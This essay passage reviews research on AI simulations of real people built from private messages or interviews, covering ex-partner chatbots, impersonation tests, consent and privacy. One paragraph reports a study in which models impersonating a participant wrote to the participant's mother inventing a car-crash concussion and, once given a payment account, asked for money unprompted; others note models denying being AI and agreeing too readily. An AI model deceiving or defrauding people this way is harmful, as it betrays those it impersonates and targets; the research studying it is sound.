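Sutton worries most about long-term dependence. People recover from a loss partly by strengthening other relationships and rebuilding a sense of who they are without the person, and a simulation helps with neither. Highload connects this to complicated grief, in which mourning stalls and continues to affect mood, health and self-esteem. Wanqiu is similarly concerned that attachment to a digital ex could keep people from forming healthy relationships with real partners. Both worries are plausible, but they rest on general knowledge of grief and relationships. Neither Highload nor Prothom Alo mentions a patient of Sutton's who had used such a tool.

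### Studies since then

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how talking to a simulated ex affects people. The closest is a randomized trial of overit, a chatbot that helps people after a breakup without playing the former partner. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain either to have one conversation with overit, usually of about 20 minutes, or only to fill in surveys. The chatbot was given the ex's first name and the participant's level of distress. It looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and helped the participant find another way to see the breakup.

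A week later, scores on a 16-item scale of breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had used the chatbot and by 3.7 points in the comparison group. After about a month, the difference had shrunk from 5.6 points to 2.6. A third of the participants did not complete the one-week survey, and the comparison group had no conversation, so some of the effect may have come from having something to talk to. But the trial weakens the argument that a user needs the ex's messages to feel better, since overit worked with little more than a first name.

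Menzel and colleagues also had to counter language models' tendency to agree with users, so they used a separate request to the model to check whether the conversation had challenged a belief. Ex.skill has no such check, and it lets the user overrule any reply that doesn't sound like the ex.

Jack Manning, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, studied people who talked to simulations of dead loved ones and found positive results, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026). *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making such a bot feel real. If this also holds for exes, a simulation could comfort the user while badly misrepresenting the person. But these findings may not apply to exes, because the user, unlike a mourner, can phone the real person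 after a good conversation with the bot.

There is even less evidence about the people simulated. *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the trend as a hazard because the monitor has found no reports of actual harm. The lack of reports is weak evidence that exes are unharmed, since most would not know they had anything to report.

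### Who owns a conversation?

A defender of Ex.skill can start from the fact that the ex wrote the messages only for the user, who already holds them lawfully. The conversation can't be divided neatly between the two people, because a message like "fine, then" means nothing without the one it answers. The user's memories are also their own, and people don't need permission to remember someone or imagine what they would say. If the user gives the tool only a paragraph of description, it doesn't process any of the ex's messages. Novelists have gone further than this by publishing books that draw on former lovers.

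Asking for consent can also be dangerous. A woman who has left a violent partner may want to use a simulation of him to rehearse the argument she never dared to have. A strict consent rule would require her to ask him first and would let him block this part of her recovery.

Most breakups are less extreme. In the trial by Menzel and colleagues, 42% of participants were still in contact with their former partner, so many users could presumably ask for consent. Some would not want to ask because they expect a refusal, but that is not a good reason to go ahead without consent.

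The defense establishes that the user has a right to the past conversation, but not a right to continue it on the ex's behalf. If a couple kept a diary together, either of them could reasonably keep a copy after they separated, but neither could add new entries in the other's handwriting, however well they knew what the other would have written. Ex.skill similarly generates new messages in the ex's voice. These may express affection, irritation or regret, and the user attributes them to someone who may have ended the relationship to stop having such conversations. If the ex has decided to stop replying, the simulation lets the user carry on as if they had not.

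This objection is weaker against some uses than others. A simulation that someone builds from memory, uses alone for an evening and then deletes is not very different from a daydream, and it would be odd to say that it wrongs anyone. The objection is stronger when the simulation draws more on the ex's own words, when its replies are more intimate, and when other people see them. It is also stronger when the user could easily talk to the real person. For example, Louismao8888, in *create-current*, offers a version that simulates a current partner for users who want to understand their partner better or practice talking to them, even though the real partner is available for both.

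The objection is strongest for sexual messages. Many couples exchange them, and a full chat export will include them unless the user removes them. The import steps in create-ex do not filter them. Whether the simulation then writes sexual replies depends on the model and its provider's rules. The ex agreed to write the original messages to this person, at that time, as part of a relationship. People can withdraw such consent at any time, and ending the relationship normally does so. A new sexual message in the ex's voice therefore simulates something the ex no longer consents to, even if only the user reads it.

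### Photos, voice notes and friends

The software reads the date and location that a camera stores in each photo file and arranges them into a timeline, so a folder of holiday pictures becomes a record of where the couple were on which days. The guide from ara.so recommends original camera files, because phones often strip the location from uploaded copies. In create-ex, the model looks at the pictures themselves only if the user selects them, so the user can leave out nude photos or pictures of other people's children, but the instructions do not tell them to.

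Prothom Alo lists voice recordings among the materials people use. The import lists of create-ex and Ex-Partner.skill do not include audio, and Zhang does not mention it, so this may be a mistake or a reference to other software. A user could still transcribe voice notes and paste in the text. Recordings reveal things that text does not, such as crying, slurred speech or someone else in the room. A user could also give the simulated ex a voice by using the recordings with separate voice-cloning software.

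Friends appear in the chats even if they never wrote to the user. Suppose a friend told the ex about a miscarriage, and the ex told the user that evening. The friend may well have assumed this would happen, since most people expect couples to share such things. The model could then store the miscarriage among the couple's shared memories, and the simulated ex could mention it a year later in front of a new partner. Even the ex's consent would not cover this use of the friend's information, and the friend never had a relationship with the user that might give the user some claim to the story. Users could avoid much of this by removing other people's names and news before uploading the chats, but doing so for two years of messages would take far longer than building the simulation.

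## How well models imitate people from their private messages

Users of Colleague.skill and Ex.skill judged their simulations from memory, with nobody to confirm what the real coworker or ex would have written. Three research teams made a more careful comparison by building simulations from private messages and testing them on people who knew the person being imitated. All three teams used models released in 2024, so someone could probably build a better imitation today.

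### Can friends tell?

In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues simulated 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them to some degree. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"), and then learned which it was. Some of the set topics needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while others called for memories, such as a favorite vacation. The researchers matched the models' reply times to the real person's typing speed so that participants could not identify a model by its instant answers.

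The team imitated people in two ways. They gave three large commercial models a sample of the person's chats in the prompt, 15 to 38 messages long, and they fine-tuned a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the person's message history. Most versions could also retrieve up to seven memories during a chat. A model made these memories by summarizing the person's past conversations and grouping the summaries into broader themes.

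| Chat partner | Taken for the real person | Average rating, general topics | Average rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chat sample and memory | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, chat sample and memory | 13% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat sample and memory | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, 500 training examples and memory | 25% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples and memory | 35% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
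| Llama, full history, no memory | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama, full history and memory | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The last row is a baseline for the others. Participants mistook someone they knew for a machine in almost three chats out of ten, so even a perfect imitation would have passed only about 71% of the time.

The commercial models wrote too neatly and with too much enthusiasm. The small model sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject for no apparent reason, probably because people in real chats often respond to events outside the conversation. Trained on 500 examples, it did as well as Claude, and the training cost less than $5 in computing.

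Participants who detected the models usually did so by asking about the present, such as a recent Super Bowl halftime show or their partner's current location. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. A model with web search could now answer a question about the halftime show, but it would still have to make up a location.

A pass rate of 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a human could do the same imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues made that comparison with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats in one room with two players, the real target and an impersonator, and has ten minutes to decide which is the target. The interrogator and any human impersonator know the target personally. The players have to discuss a set emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify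 the target just by asking about something like last year's birthday present.

The researchers first ran the game with people only. In ten groups of three friends, the interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Those who guessed wrong still reported an average confidence of 72%.

The team then tested the simulation of the lead author, which retrieved passages from his old messages, with 20 of his friends, who did not know that an AI was playing. In ten games, the simulation took the author's place while one friend impersonated him and another judged. The judges picked the simulation over the friend in seven of them. In 20 further games, the judges chose between the simulation and the author himself, and they picked the author in 13.

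Judges found the simulation more convincing than the author's friends and less convincing than the author, but the numbers are too small to establish either difference. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The author also had to keep up two chats at once in the later games, and by then his friends had already read some of the simulation's messages. The interviews afterwards are more informative. Asked directly whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends said they had not suspected it.

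### Strangers are easier to fool

Both of those experiments used only judges who knew the target. Guo's Individual Turing Test, published in March 2026, used both friends and strangers as judges. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages (72,652 after cleaning) and answered 60 questions. Half were everyday chat ("What news did you see recently?") and half asked for opinions or preferences. Five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the same questions. One used fine-tuning, one used retrieval, and one used a more structured memory of past conversations. The other two combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or the structured memory.

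The judges saw the six replies to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers, who received a short profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

The friends put the real reply first more often than any simulated one, including those from the best simulation, which combined fine-tuning and memory. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.006). The strangers, who knew only the volunteer's profile, judged a simulation to be more like the volunteer than the real replies were, a result that chance would produce even more rarely (p = 0.00000005).

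The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, and its statistical tests count every ranking as independent even though the same few people made them all. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because a stranger can compare a reply with little more than a general idea of how such a person might talk.

It is less clear what a judge has to know to catch the model. Shi and colleagues found that how often participants texted the person and their experience with AI predicted who would catch it, but closeness did not. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted. A father who phones his daughter instead of texting her may therefore be nearly as easy to fool by text as a stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues found no clear relationship between closeness and success either, though they ran so few games that they could have missed one. In their all-human rounds, the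 closest group of friends guessed wrong every time, while the next two closest groups guessed right every time. Knowing someone well helps friends imitate them as well as recognize them.

### Sounding like someone and agreeing with them

Guo's comparison of methods shows that a simulation can sound right and still misstate what the person thinks. When asked whether the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The model with fine-tuning alone produced a reply that it was a tough choice and both had their appeal, followed by the same question back. That reply would be natural in a chat, but it wasn't the volunteer's opinion. The version with both fine-tuning and memory produced the answer that small cities were too slow to live in, and judges ranked it highest of the five simulations on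 that question.

Fine-tuning on a person's messages changes a model's writing style on every subject, so the person's short sentences and favorite expressions appear throughout its output. It does not reliably store specific details, such as what the person said about cities in one conversation six years ago. Retrieval can add that conversation to the model's prompt, but a model without fine-tuning then describes it in its default style instead of the person's.

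Combining fine-tuning with retrieval worked best. Judges who knew the volunteer preferred the combination to retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and to fine-tuning alone in 61%. They also preferred fine-tuning alone to retrieval alone in 61%, which suggests that even friends may give a lot of weight to style. Using more years of messages also helped, up to about eight years. Beyond that, scores for similarity to the volunteer's wording leveled off, perhaps because the volunteer no longer wrote or thought as they had in the oldest messages.

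Three versions of the model, all built from the same archive, gave different answers when asked about favorite films and shows. The fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction; the version with retrieval named action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*; and a combined version named science fiction, such as *Interstellar*. Each reply sounds like a person with settled tastes, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

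The table from Shi and colleagues suggests the same. Adding memory to the fully trained Llama raised its ratings on personal topics and slightly lowered them on general ones, where the model sometimes brought up irrelevant details it had remembered. Neither change is large compared with the margin of error.

The Personal Imitation Game used retrieval without fine-tuning, but its simulation still picked up the author's style and, if anything, exaggerated it. Friends noticed too many emojis, a "Yo bruh" that appeared three times in the same format, and a "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. The archive also contained facts about the author, but the simulation seldom used them. When the author mentioned New Orleans, one friend recognized him because they had been to a bachelor party there. The simulation received the same exchange but did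 not respond to it. In another game, it mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit at a New York museum, and a friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

The model was also too agreeable. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't answer, whereas the real author "would've pushed back". The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may be partly responsible. But this fault is a more serious problem than the emojis for someone who simulates an ex to find out how they would react to an accusation.

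*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on public social media posts, Telegram messages and characters from novels, and scored six abilities separately. With samples of a person's past writing in the prompt, the models did best at word choice and consistency of opinion, and worst at tone and at recalling facts about the person. A model may therefore use someone's vocabulary but miss whether they would be warm or sarcastic. The models were also much better at recognizing a person than at imitating them. GPT-5 picked the real reply from four options in 71% of cases on average, but when it wrote a reply itself, a judging model preferred that reply to three decoys only 49% of the time.

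The best evidence that a model can imitate how a person talks without matching their judgments comes from recorded video calls, not private messages. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built simulations of 710 people who had talked to strangers in an earlier study and rated how much they liked those strangers. The simulations of each pair held their own first conversation, then rated each other from 1 to 7. The average of their two ratings correlated modestly with the real pair's average (0.28).

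The researchers then tried to make the simulations talk more like their originals. This did not help in their preplanned test, and in a later exploratory round it cut the correlation to 0.09. The extra training also damaged the conversations, and simulations trained on people's own speech repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls. The drop therefore does not prove that a better voice makes judgment worse, but there was no sign that sounding more like someone brought a simulation closer to their opinions.

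Individual opinions were even harder to imitate. When two people had liked each other unequally, the ordinary simulations correctly identified who had liked the other more in 53% to 54% of pairs, about as well as guessing. They also underestimated how much people had liked each other, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 compared with a real average of 6.0. A user who asked such a simulation "Did you like me?" would tend to get a less friendly answer than the truth.

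### Who would believe it

The judges in the message experiments had been told to look for an impostor. People who receive an ordinary message get no such warning, and Wellyanto and colleagues cite research showing that people normally assume others are who they appear to be. A simulation that fooled some suspicious friends would probably fool more people if they had no reason to be suspicious.

The strangers in the Individual Turing Test knew the volunteer's work history, education and demographic details, which is roughly what an employer learns from a job application. A hiring manager would be in much the same position as those strangers if someone sent the company a screenshot of a simulated message in which a job candidate appears to insult a former manager. The candidate's friends might notice that she never uses an emoji that appears in the message, but the company is unlikely to ask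 them.

A simulation can match a person's style and still mislead outsiders if its source messages come from only one setting. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early version built only from one author's WhatsApp chats, mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one built only from his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. Each version accurately reflected only how he behaved with certain people. A simulation built from an ex's private chats shows how the ex behaved with one partner, but an employer or new partner who sees it may take this for the ex's whole character. In terms of contextual integrity, the simulation moves behavior from one setting into another.

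The lonely user who builds a simulated ex should be among the hardest people to fool, because they know the ex well, probably texted them every day, and know they are talking to software. But they are not looking for signs that the messages are fake, and each correction they make removes an odd emoji or phrase that would have reminded them that the ex did not write the message. Although they can compare the simulation's style with thousands of real messages, they may have nothing to check its account of the breakup against.

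Relatives can be targets as well. Shi and colleagues tested whether models would use an imitation to get money. In one example, Claude posed as a participant writing to their mother, described a concussion from a car crash, mentioned that the parents had helped buy the car, and asked for help with a medical bill of more than $2,000. Many models refused when the researchers asked for this directly. But when the researchers supplied the name of a payment account, models began asking for money without being told to. The detail about the car makes the message believable, and it is the sort of detail an archive of family chats contains.

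### The other people in the archives

Every message archive includes people whom nobody is trying to simulate, and the three teams treated them differently. Shi and colleagues asked both sides of each conversation for permission and left out messages from anyone who did not give it. The people who supplied the archives ran the processing software themselves, so the researchers did not see the raw messages. The suppliers also controlled what the models sent during the tests. The 44% pass rate therefore came from conversations in which everyone had given permission, so asking for it did not prevent convincing imitation, at least in this kind of research.

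Guo had ethics approval, anonymized the archive and removed sensitive personal information, but does not report asking the volunteer's correspondents.

Wellyanto and colleagues did not ask permission from the other people in the lead author's archive, who included friends, colleagues and former partners. Their university's ethics board reviewed the study. To try to protect the people in the archive, the team let only the lead author read their messages. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced names with codes and deleted the list matching names to codes. The original messages stayed on his device, and only the edited text went to Google's servers. A researcher watched every game, ready to stop it if the simulation mentioned a friend's name or another private detail, which did not happen. The team destroyed the processed data at the end.

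These are serious precautions, but they protect people from exposure without giving them a choice. They also work less well when the audience is mutual friends, who may recognize a story about a divorce even without a name. The precautions took a lot of effort too, because to sort his archive the author had to reread exchanges with former partners and the confidences of friends who had since died.

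Private users have little reason to remove names in the same way. Wellyanto and colleagues note that removing names can keep a system from recalling useful information. For example, someone who wants a simulated ex to remember a holiday with friends would want the friends' names left in.

### Consent controls in messaging apps

Wellyanto and colleagues propose that messaging platforms such as WhatsApp tell the other people in a conversation when someone connects an AI system to their shared messages, let them refuse for that conversation, and let them withdraw permission later. The AI company would struggle to do this because it deals only with the user, whereas the platform can reach both sides. The researchers treat notice as the minimum. They leave open whether AI access should be on or off by default, since no platform could collect permission from everyone in a ten-year archive.

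They say the problem became concrete with OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin, released commercially in August 2026, which needs permission only from the Mac's owner. Apple encrypts iMessages in transit between devices, but Sataua explains that the plugin reads them on the Mac after they have been decrypted. This is a weakness in the proposal, because a consent setting in the messaging service would not control software that reads the decrypted copies.

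Apple could do more than most platforms because it makes both the messaging app and the operating system. On iPhones, no app can read another app's data by default, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Gurman reports that Apple also previously shut down Beeper Mini, an outside app that helped bring iMessage to Android phones.

In October 2026, Apple promised tighter controls on Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that the plugin requires. Some users had complained that Meta's AI agent, Muse, was reading their private messages, though Meta replied that it could do so only after the user had turned on two settings. Apple acknowledged, in a statement quoted in The National's *Apple to tighten Mac privacy controls against AI agents* (2026), that such access can "compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with". Apple promised a more explicit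 step for the Mac's owner, but did not offer the people messaging the owner any notice or way to refuse.

Some dating apps already protect the other person in a conversation more strongly. When the Personal Imitation Game's lead author requested his data from Tinder and Hinge, he received only the messages he had sent. Anyone who wants to simulate a former match has to copy that person's messages from the screen, which is tedious enough to discourage casual use.

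Extending this rule to every messaging app would hurt people who need complete conversations for other reasons, such as proving that a former partner threatened them. Notices could also hurt them, because a woman who used an AI system to organize those threats for her lawyer would not want the app to tell the man who sent them. A platform could avoid the first problem by applying its controls only to direct AI connections, but users could still export their conversations and upload them to a chatbot, as people who simulate their exes already do.

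Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown process for simulations built without permission. It would be modeled on American copyright law and let the simulated person file a claim of "identity infringement". This could work for a public chatbot that carries someone's name. It would do little for a person whose ex keeps the simulation only on a laptop, because that person would first have to find out about it.

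## Simulation with consent: the Stanford study of 1,052 adults

Someone who agrees to be simulated can supply far better source material than old chats. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) paid American adults to talk about their lives for two hours, then tested whether a language model could predict their answers to other questions. The participants knew the aim was to simulate them. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, first used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by late 2026 had redone the analysis on the same interviews with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

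### An interview, a survey and a retest

In the summer of 2024, each participant spoke to an AI interviewer named Isabella, which introduced itself as an AI. The script came from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of everyday life in the United States. The interview began with the participant's life story and went on to arrests, depression, drinking, debts, politics and religion. Isabella also generated about 82 follow-up questions per interview. Participants said about 6,500 words on average.

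They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of $5 to share with another participant. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and 1,052 people completed both rounds. Participants received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 from the games.

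The repeat was needed because people are not perfectly consistent. Participants gave the same survey answer both times in 79.5% of cases, so a simulation that matched 79.5% of their first answers would predict those answers as well as their own later answers did.

The researchers put each person's interview transcript, their other survey answers, or both into a prompt and asked the model to predict how the person had answered up to four questions at a time. They did not train a separate model for each person. The prompt never included the survey answers the model had to predict. When the model was predicting a personality trait, the researchers withheld every questionnaire answer about that trait.

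An interview can still contain the answer to a survey question, as when someone tells Isabella that they are divorced and the survey asks about marital status. The researchers therefore checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated an interview question, leaving 150. If they had kept those questions, simulations built from interviews alone would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

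### What 72.8% means

The table shows how often the model chose the participant's exact answer, depending on what it was given. The last two columns give two measures of success based on the same scores.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of participants' own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
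| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each score by 79.5. The best simulations score 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%. By the same calculation, someone who knows nothing about the participant and always guesses the most common answer scores 75%, so 92% does not mean that the model reproduced almost the whole person.

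The last column uses that guess as its baseline. Information about the individual could help to predict the 20.2 percentage points between 59.3% and 79.5%. The best simulations gained 13.5 of those points, or 67%.

This is the fairer figure for judging privacy, because correctly guessing that a participant gives the same answer as most Americans reveals almost nothing about that participant. The model could gain the 13.5 points only by using what the participant had disclosed. Two thirds of the gap is still a lot to learn from one long conversation and a questionnaire.

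Even this figure can hide a serious loss of privacy, because it averages questions that differ widely in sensitivity. Suppose 5% of people would answer yes to a question about a stigmatized illness. Guessing "no" for everyone would be 95% accurate. A simulation that correctly identified every person with the illness would seriously violate their privacy, but it would add only five points on that question and almost nothing to the overall average.

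Asking a simulation the same question twice is a poor way to check it, because simulations tend to repeat their answers even when they are wrong. When Park and colleagues ran the best simulations a second time for 200 people, 95% of the survey answers were the same, compared with 80% for the people themselves.

### Personality and money

The simulations also predicted personality well. For each participant, the researchers compared predicted and actual scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. A correlation of 1 would mean the model got the pattern of high and low traits exactly right. The average correlation was 0.86 when the model had the interview and survey answers and 0.73 when it had only demographics. When participants retook the test themselves, the average correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.95.

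Interview and survey answers did not improve predictions in the money games over demographics alone. The correlation between a participant's five choices and the simulated ones was 0.45 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.56 with demographics alone. Even these correlations overstate how well the simulations captured individual differences, because a model can score well just by predicting that people give up more money in some games than in others. Within a single game, the simulations barely distinguished generous participants from selfish ones. The average correlation was 0.11, while participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44.

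One likely reason is that the interviews contained little relevant evidence. When the researchers had Claude search the transcripts for clues to how people would play, it found a basis for a prediction in only 5.5% of cases. What people say about their lives and opinions may also be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake. Asking a simulated coworker whether he would take credit for another person's work is a question about behavior of this kind, so the answer is likely to be much less accurate than the survey results suggest.

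The team also ran five experiments in which participants saw different versions of a situation, such as a nursing home employee switching patients' medications deliberately or by accident. The best simulations exaggerated the difference between responses to the versions, typically about fivefold. If this carries over to private use, a simulated ex's reactions to several apologies would differ much more than the real ex's would.

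### Where the 85% figure comes from

The study's most quoted figure, 85%, comes from the 2024 version. Using GPT-4o and the interview alone, the simulations gave the same answers as the participants 68.85% of the time. When asked again, the participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, and 68.85 ÷ 81.25 is 0.85. The 85% is easy to misread as the share of answers the model got right. It also has the same weakness as the 92% figure, since simulations given only basic demographics scored 71% on this scale.

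Those calculations used all 177 survey questions, including the 27 that the researchers later removed. On the remaining 150, GPT-4o answered 65.6% correctly from the interview transcripts, and Claude later answered 69.4% correctly from the same transcripts. Measured from the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, GPT-4o closed 31% of the gap and Claude closed 50%, although the participants had disclosed nothing more.

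### A correlation of 0.20

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, which asked, for instance, whether they would share an article or what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants. Across 164 outcomes, the real and simulated answers had an average correlation of about 0.20, which the researchers liken to the correlation between height and intelligence.

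The researchers also measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for versions given only demographics and 0.734 for versions given no personal information. By this measure, hundreds of extra answers per person added almost no accuracy.

The Stanford results conflict with those of Peng and colleagues partly because the two teams correlated different things. The Stanford personality figure of 0.86 compares several scores for one person, so a simulation can do well by reproducing what people are generally like. For example, a simulation might give the same answers for everybody, agreeing strongly that children should learn honesty and weakly that taxes should rise. Most people would rank the two statements in the same order, so the simulated answers would rise and fall with each person's real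 ones, even though the simulation cannot identify who wants higher taxes. Peng and colleagues compared different people on one outcome at a time, so reproducing what people are generally like would not raise their correlations.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference. When Park and colleagues compared people on one question at a time, their best simulations still had a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. The type of correlation they used tends to be higher than the ordinary kind, but the difference from 0.20 is too large for that to be the main reason.

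The questions probably matter more. The Stanford model often had closely related information. For example, when it predicted a participant's view of sex before marriage, it had their answer about sex between young teenagers. In the other study, the model had to predict people's reactions to unfamiliar material from personality tests and reasoning problems. The Stanford simulations also had little relevant information for the money games, where the correlation was even lower than 0.20.

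Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version they tested exceeded 0.23, so a newer model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Both sets of results can be right, because a simulation can be fairly accurate on subjects close to what the person has disclosed and little better than a stereotype on others. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that their video-call simulations could hold a conversation but predicted individual opinions poorly.

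A user cannot easily tell when a simulation has moved from one kind of subject to the other, because its replies sound equally personal on both. In the study by Peng and colleagues, simulated answers were on average about twice as far from the real person's answers as from those of a version given only the person's demographics. The best Stanford simulations, however, agreed slightly more often with the participant (73%) than with the demographic prediction (69%).

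### What the participants agreed to

The Stanford team spent more than six months working with the university's ethics board on the consent procedure. Participants learned that researchers would use their data to build models that "simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations or respond to certain survey questions". They also learned that other academics might get access to the models and the data.

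The researchers replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but did not promise anonymity, and could hardly have done so, since the interview asked for a date of birth, a birthplace and a detailed account of the person's work. They warned that personal history or political views might leak through later use, and that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and infer more than was then possible. The improvement from GPT-4o to Claude has since confirmed this warning. The team had promised to tell participants about significant changes in the models' abilities that might affect their privacy.

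Participants can withdraw at any time, even after the study, and the team will honor requests to remove data for 25 years "to the best of our ability". If a simulation runs from a transcript in its prompt, deleting the transcript is enough to remove it. But the team also fine-tuned models on participants' interviews and answers as a comparison, and it would have to discard or retrain those models to remove a participant's data.

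The research team has also changed its plans for who may question the simulations. The 2024 version proposed an "agent bank" modeled partly on how genome banks control access to DNA data. Anyone would be able to see combined results for fixed tasks, while researchers who passed a review could get individual responses to their own tasks. The safeguards included usage audits and a ban on commercial use.

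The current arrangement is more cautious. The code and the combined results are public. Academics can apply for individual participants' answers to the fixed questionnaires, with names removed, and for the simulated answers to the same questions. The team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and its data statement describes no way for outside researchers to ask individual simulations new questions.

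This restraint makes the research harder to check. Peng and colleagues complain that outsiders could not properly evaluate the original result without the data, and they published their own data in full. An earlier dataset on the same participants, containing the answers used to build the simulations, had already been downloaded about 15,000 times. Anyone with a copy can build a simulation of one of these people and ask it anything. The researchers withhold the participants' identification numbers from the recruitment site, and survey answers identify people less readily than a life story does. But if a participant changed their mind, no one could now recall every copy.

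Three of the Stanford researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns shares in it. Peng and colleagues report that it raised $100 million. The study's data collection predates the company, and the consent terms limit the participants' data to academic research, so Simile cannot sell simulations of them. But the participants helped show that the method works, and their consent gives them no say in how others apply it. A rule about data does not cover uses of the method, and it probably shouldn't, since volunteers in medical trials don't control later uses of a treatment either.

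### Can anyone agree to questions nobody has asked yet?

In an ordinary survey, people agree to take part and then decide whether to answer each question as they hear it. Participants could also refuse Isabella's questions, and it had instructions to change the subject if they did so for privacy reasons. A simulation removes that decision. If a participant declines to discuss abortion, a researcher can later ask the simulation about it, and the model will produce an answer.

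The participant may not have even touched on the subject of a survey question. For 200 participants, Claude checked whether each transcript contained the answers to the survey questions. On political attitudes and votes, participants had stated the answer in 2% of cases and either stated or implied it in 26%. So in about three quarters of cases, the model produced a political answer that the participant had neither given nor clearly hinted at. Some of the answers counted as implied had only weak support. For example, one participant's view of the death penalty was inferred from a remark about being very liberal on almost everything.

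People give open-ended consent elsewhere. A patient can appoint a relative to make medical decisions that neither of them can foresee, and donors let biobanks use their tissue in research that nobody has designed yet. These arrangements seem acceptable because they have safeguards that don't depend on the patient or donor foreseeing every decision. The relative has a duty to act in the patient's interest and can ask what the patient wants while the patient can still answer. A biobank has a committee that can reject a study.

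The same reasoning suggests that people can consent in advance to being simulated, but only within limits that someone enforces. A participant can sensibly agree to let academics ask their simulation the questions in a published survey and report combined results, because they can read the survey and imagine the worst outcome. Agreeing to let anyone ask anything makes much less sense, because the participant cannot know what they are giving up. On this view, the Stanford team's current rules fit the participants' consent better than open-ended questioning of individual simulations would. It would be even better to let participants exclude subjects, such as their health or marriage, just as they can decline to answer a question in person.

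Consent also weakens with time. A participant who was 30 in 2024 will be 55 when the promise to remove data expires. The transcript will still describe them at 30, but models will have become much better at drawing conclusions from it. Their consent in 2024 is weak evidence that they would agree in 2049, even if they never withdrew.

The participants could not consent for the relatives they mentioned, who are in the same position as the friends who appear in an ex's chats. The script asked whether family members had been arrested and how their loved ones' health was. The restrictions on access give some protection to, for example, a participant's brother who has a conviction, but he has no right to withdraw.

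### The feminist critique of research clones

In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) objects to researchers copying people without asking them. Her main example is a 2024 study by Prateek Puri and colleagues, who downloaded the posting histories of more than 10,000 social media users and simulated those users to study how misinformation spreads. Brooke calls this researcher-driven cloning and distinguishes it from research in which people volunteer their data and give explicit consent. Her central objection does not apply to the Stanford study, which had such consent.

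Her argument draws on feminist theories in which a person's agency depends on relationships and on who holds power, rather than being a fixed property that researchers can extract from data. A woman may discuss politics freely in a private group but keep quiet in a public thread where she expects abuse. A clone built from her public posts would reproduce her silence as if it were her character. Brooke adds that the people such copies misrepresent often already have less power. She compares the practice to the case of Henrietta Lacks, a Black American patient whose cells became a standard tool of medical research without her consent.

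No researcher who builds such clones appears to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to a reply comes from the ethics board in Puri's study, which, Brooke reports, considered consent unnecessary because the data were public. That is a reasonable answer to an objection about reading the posts, but not to her objection that a replica generates new behavior for a person instead of recording what the person did. The board might still have had a good case if the researchers published only network-wide patterns and never examined what a particular clone did, since no one could then attribute an invented statement to a particular user.

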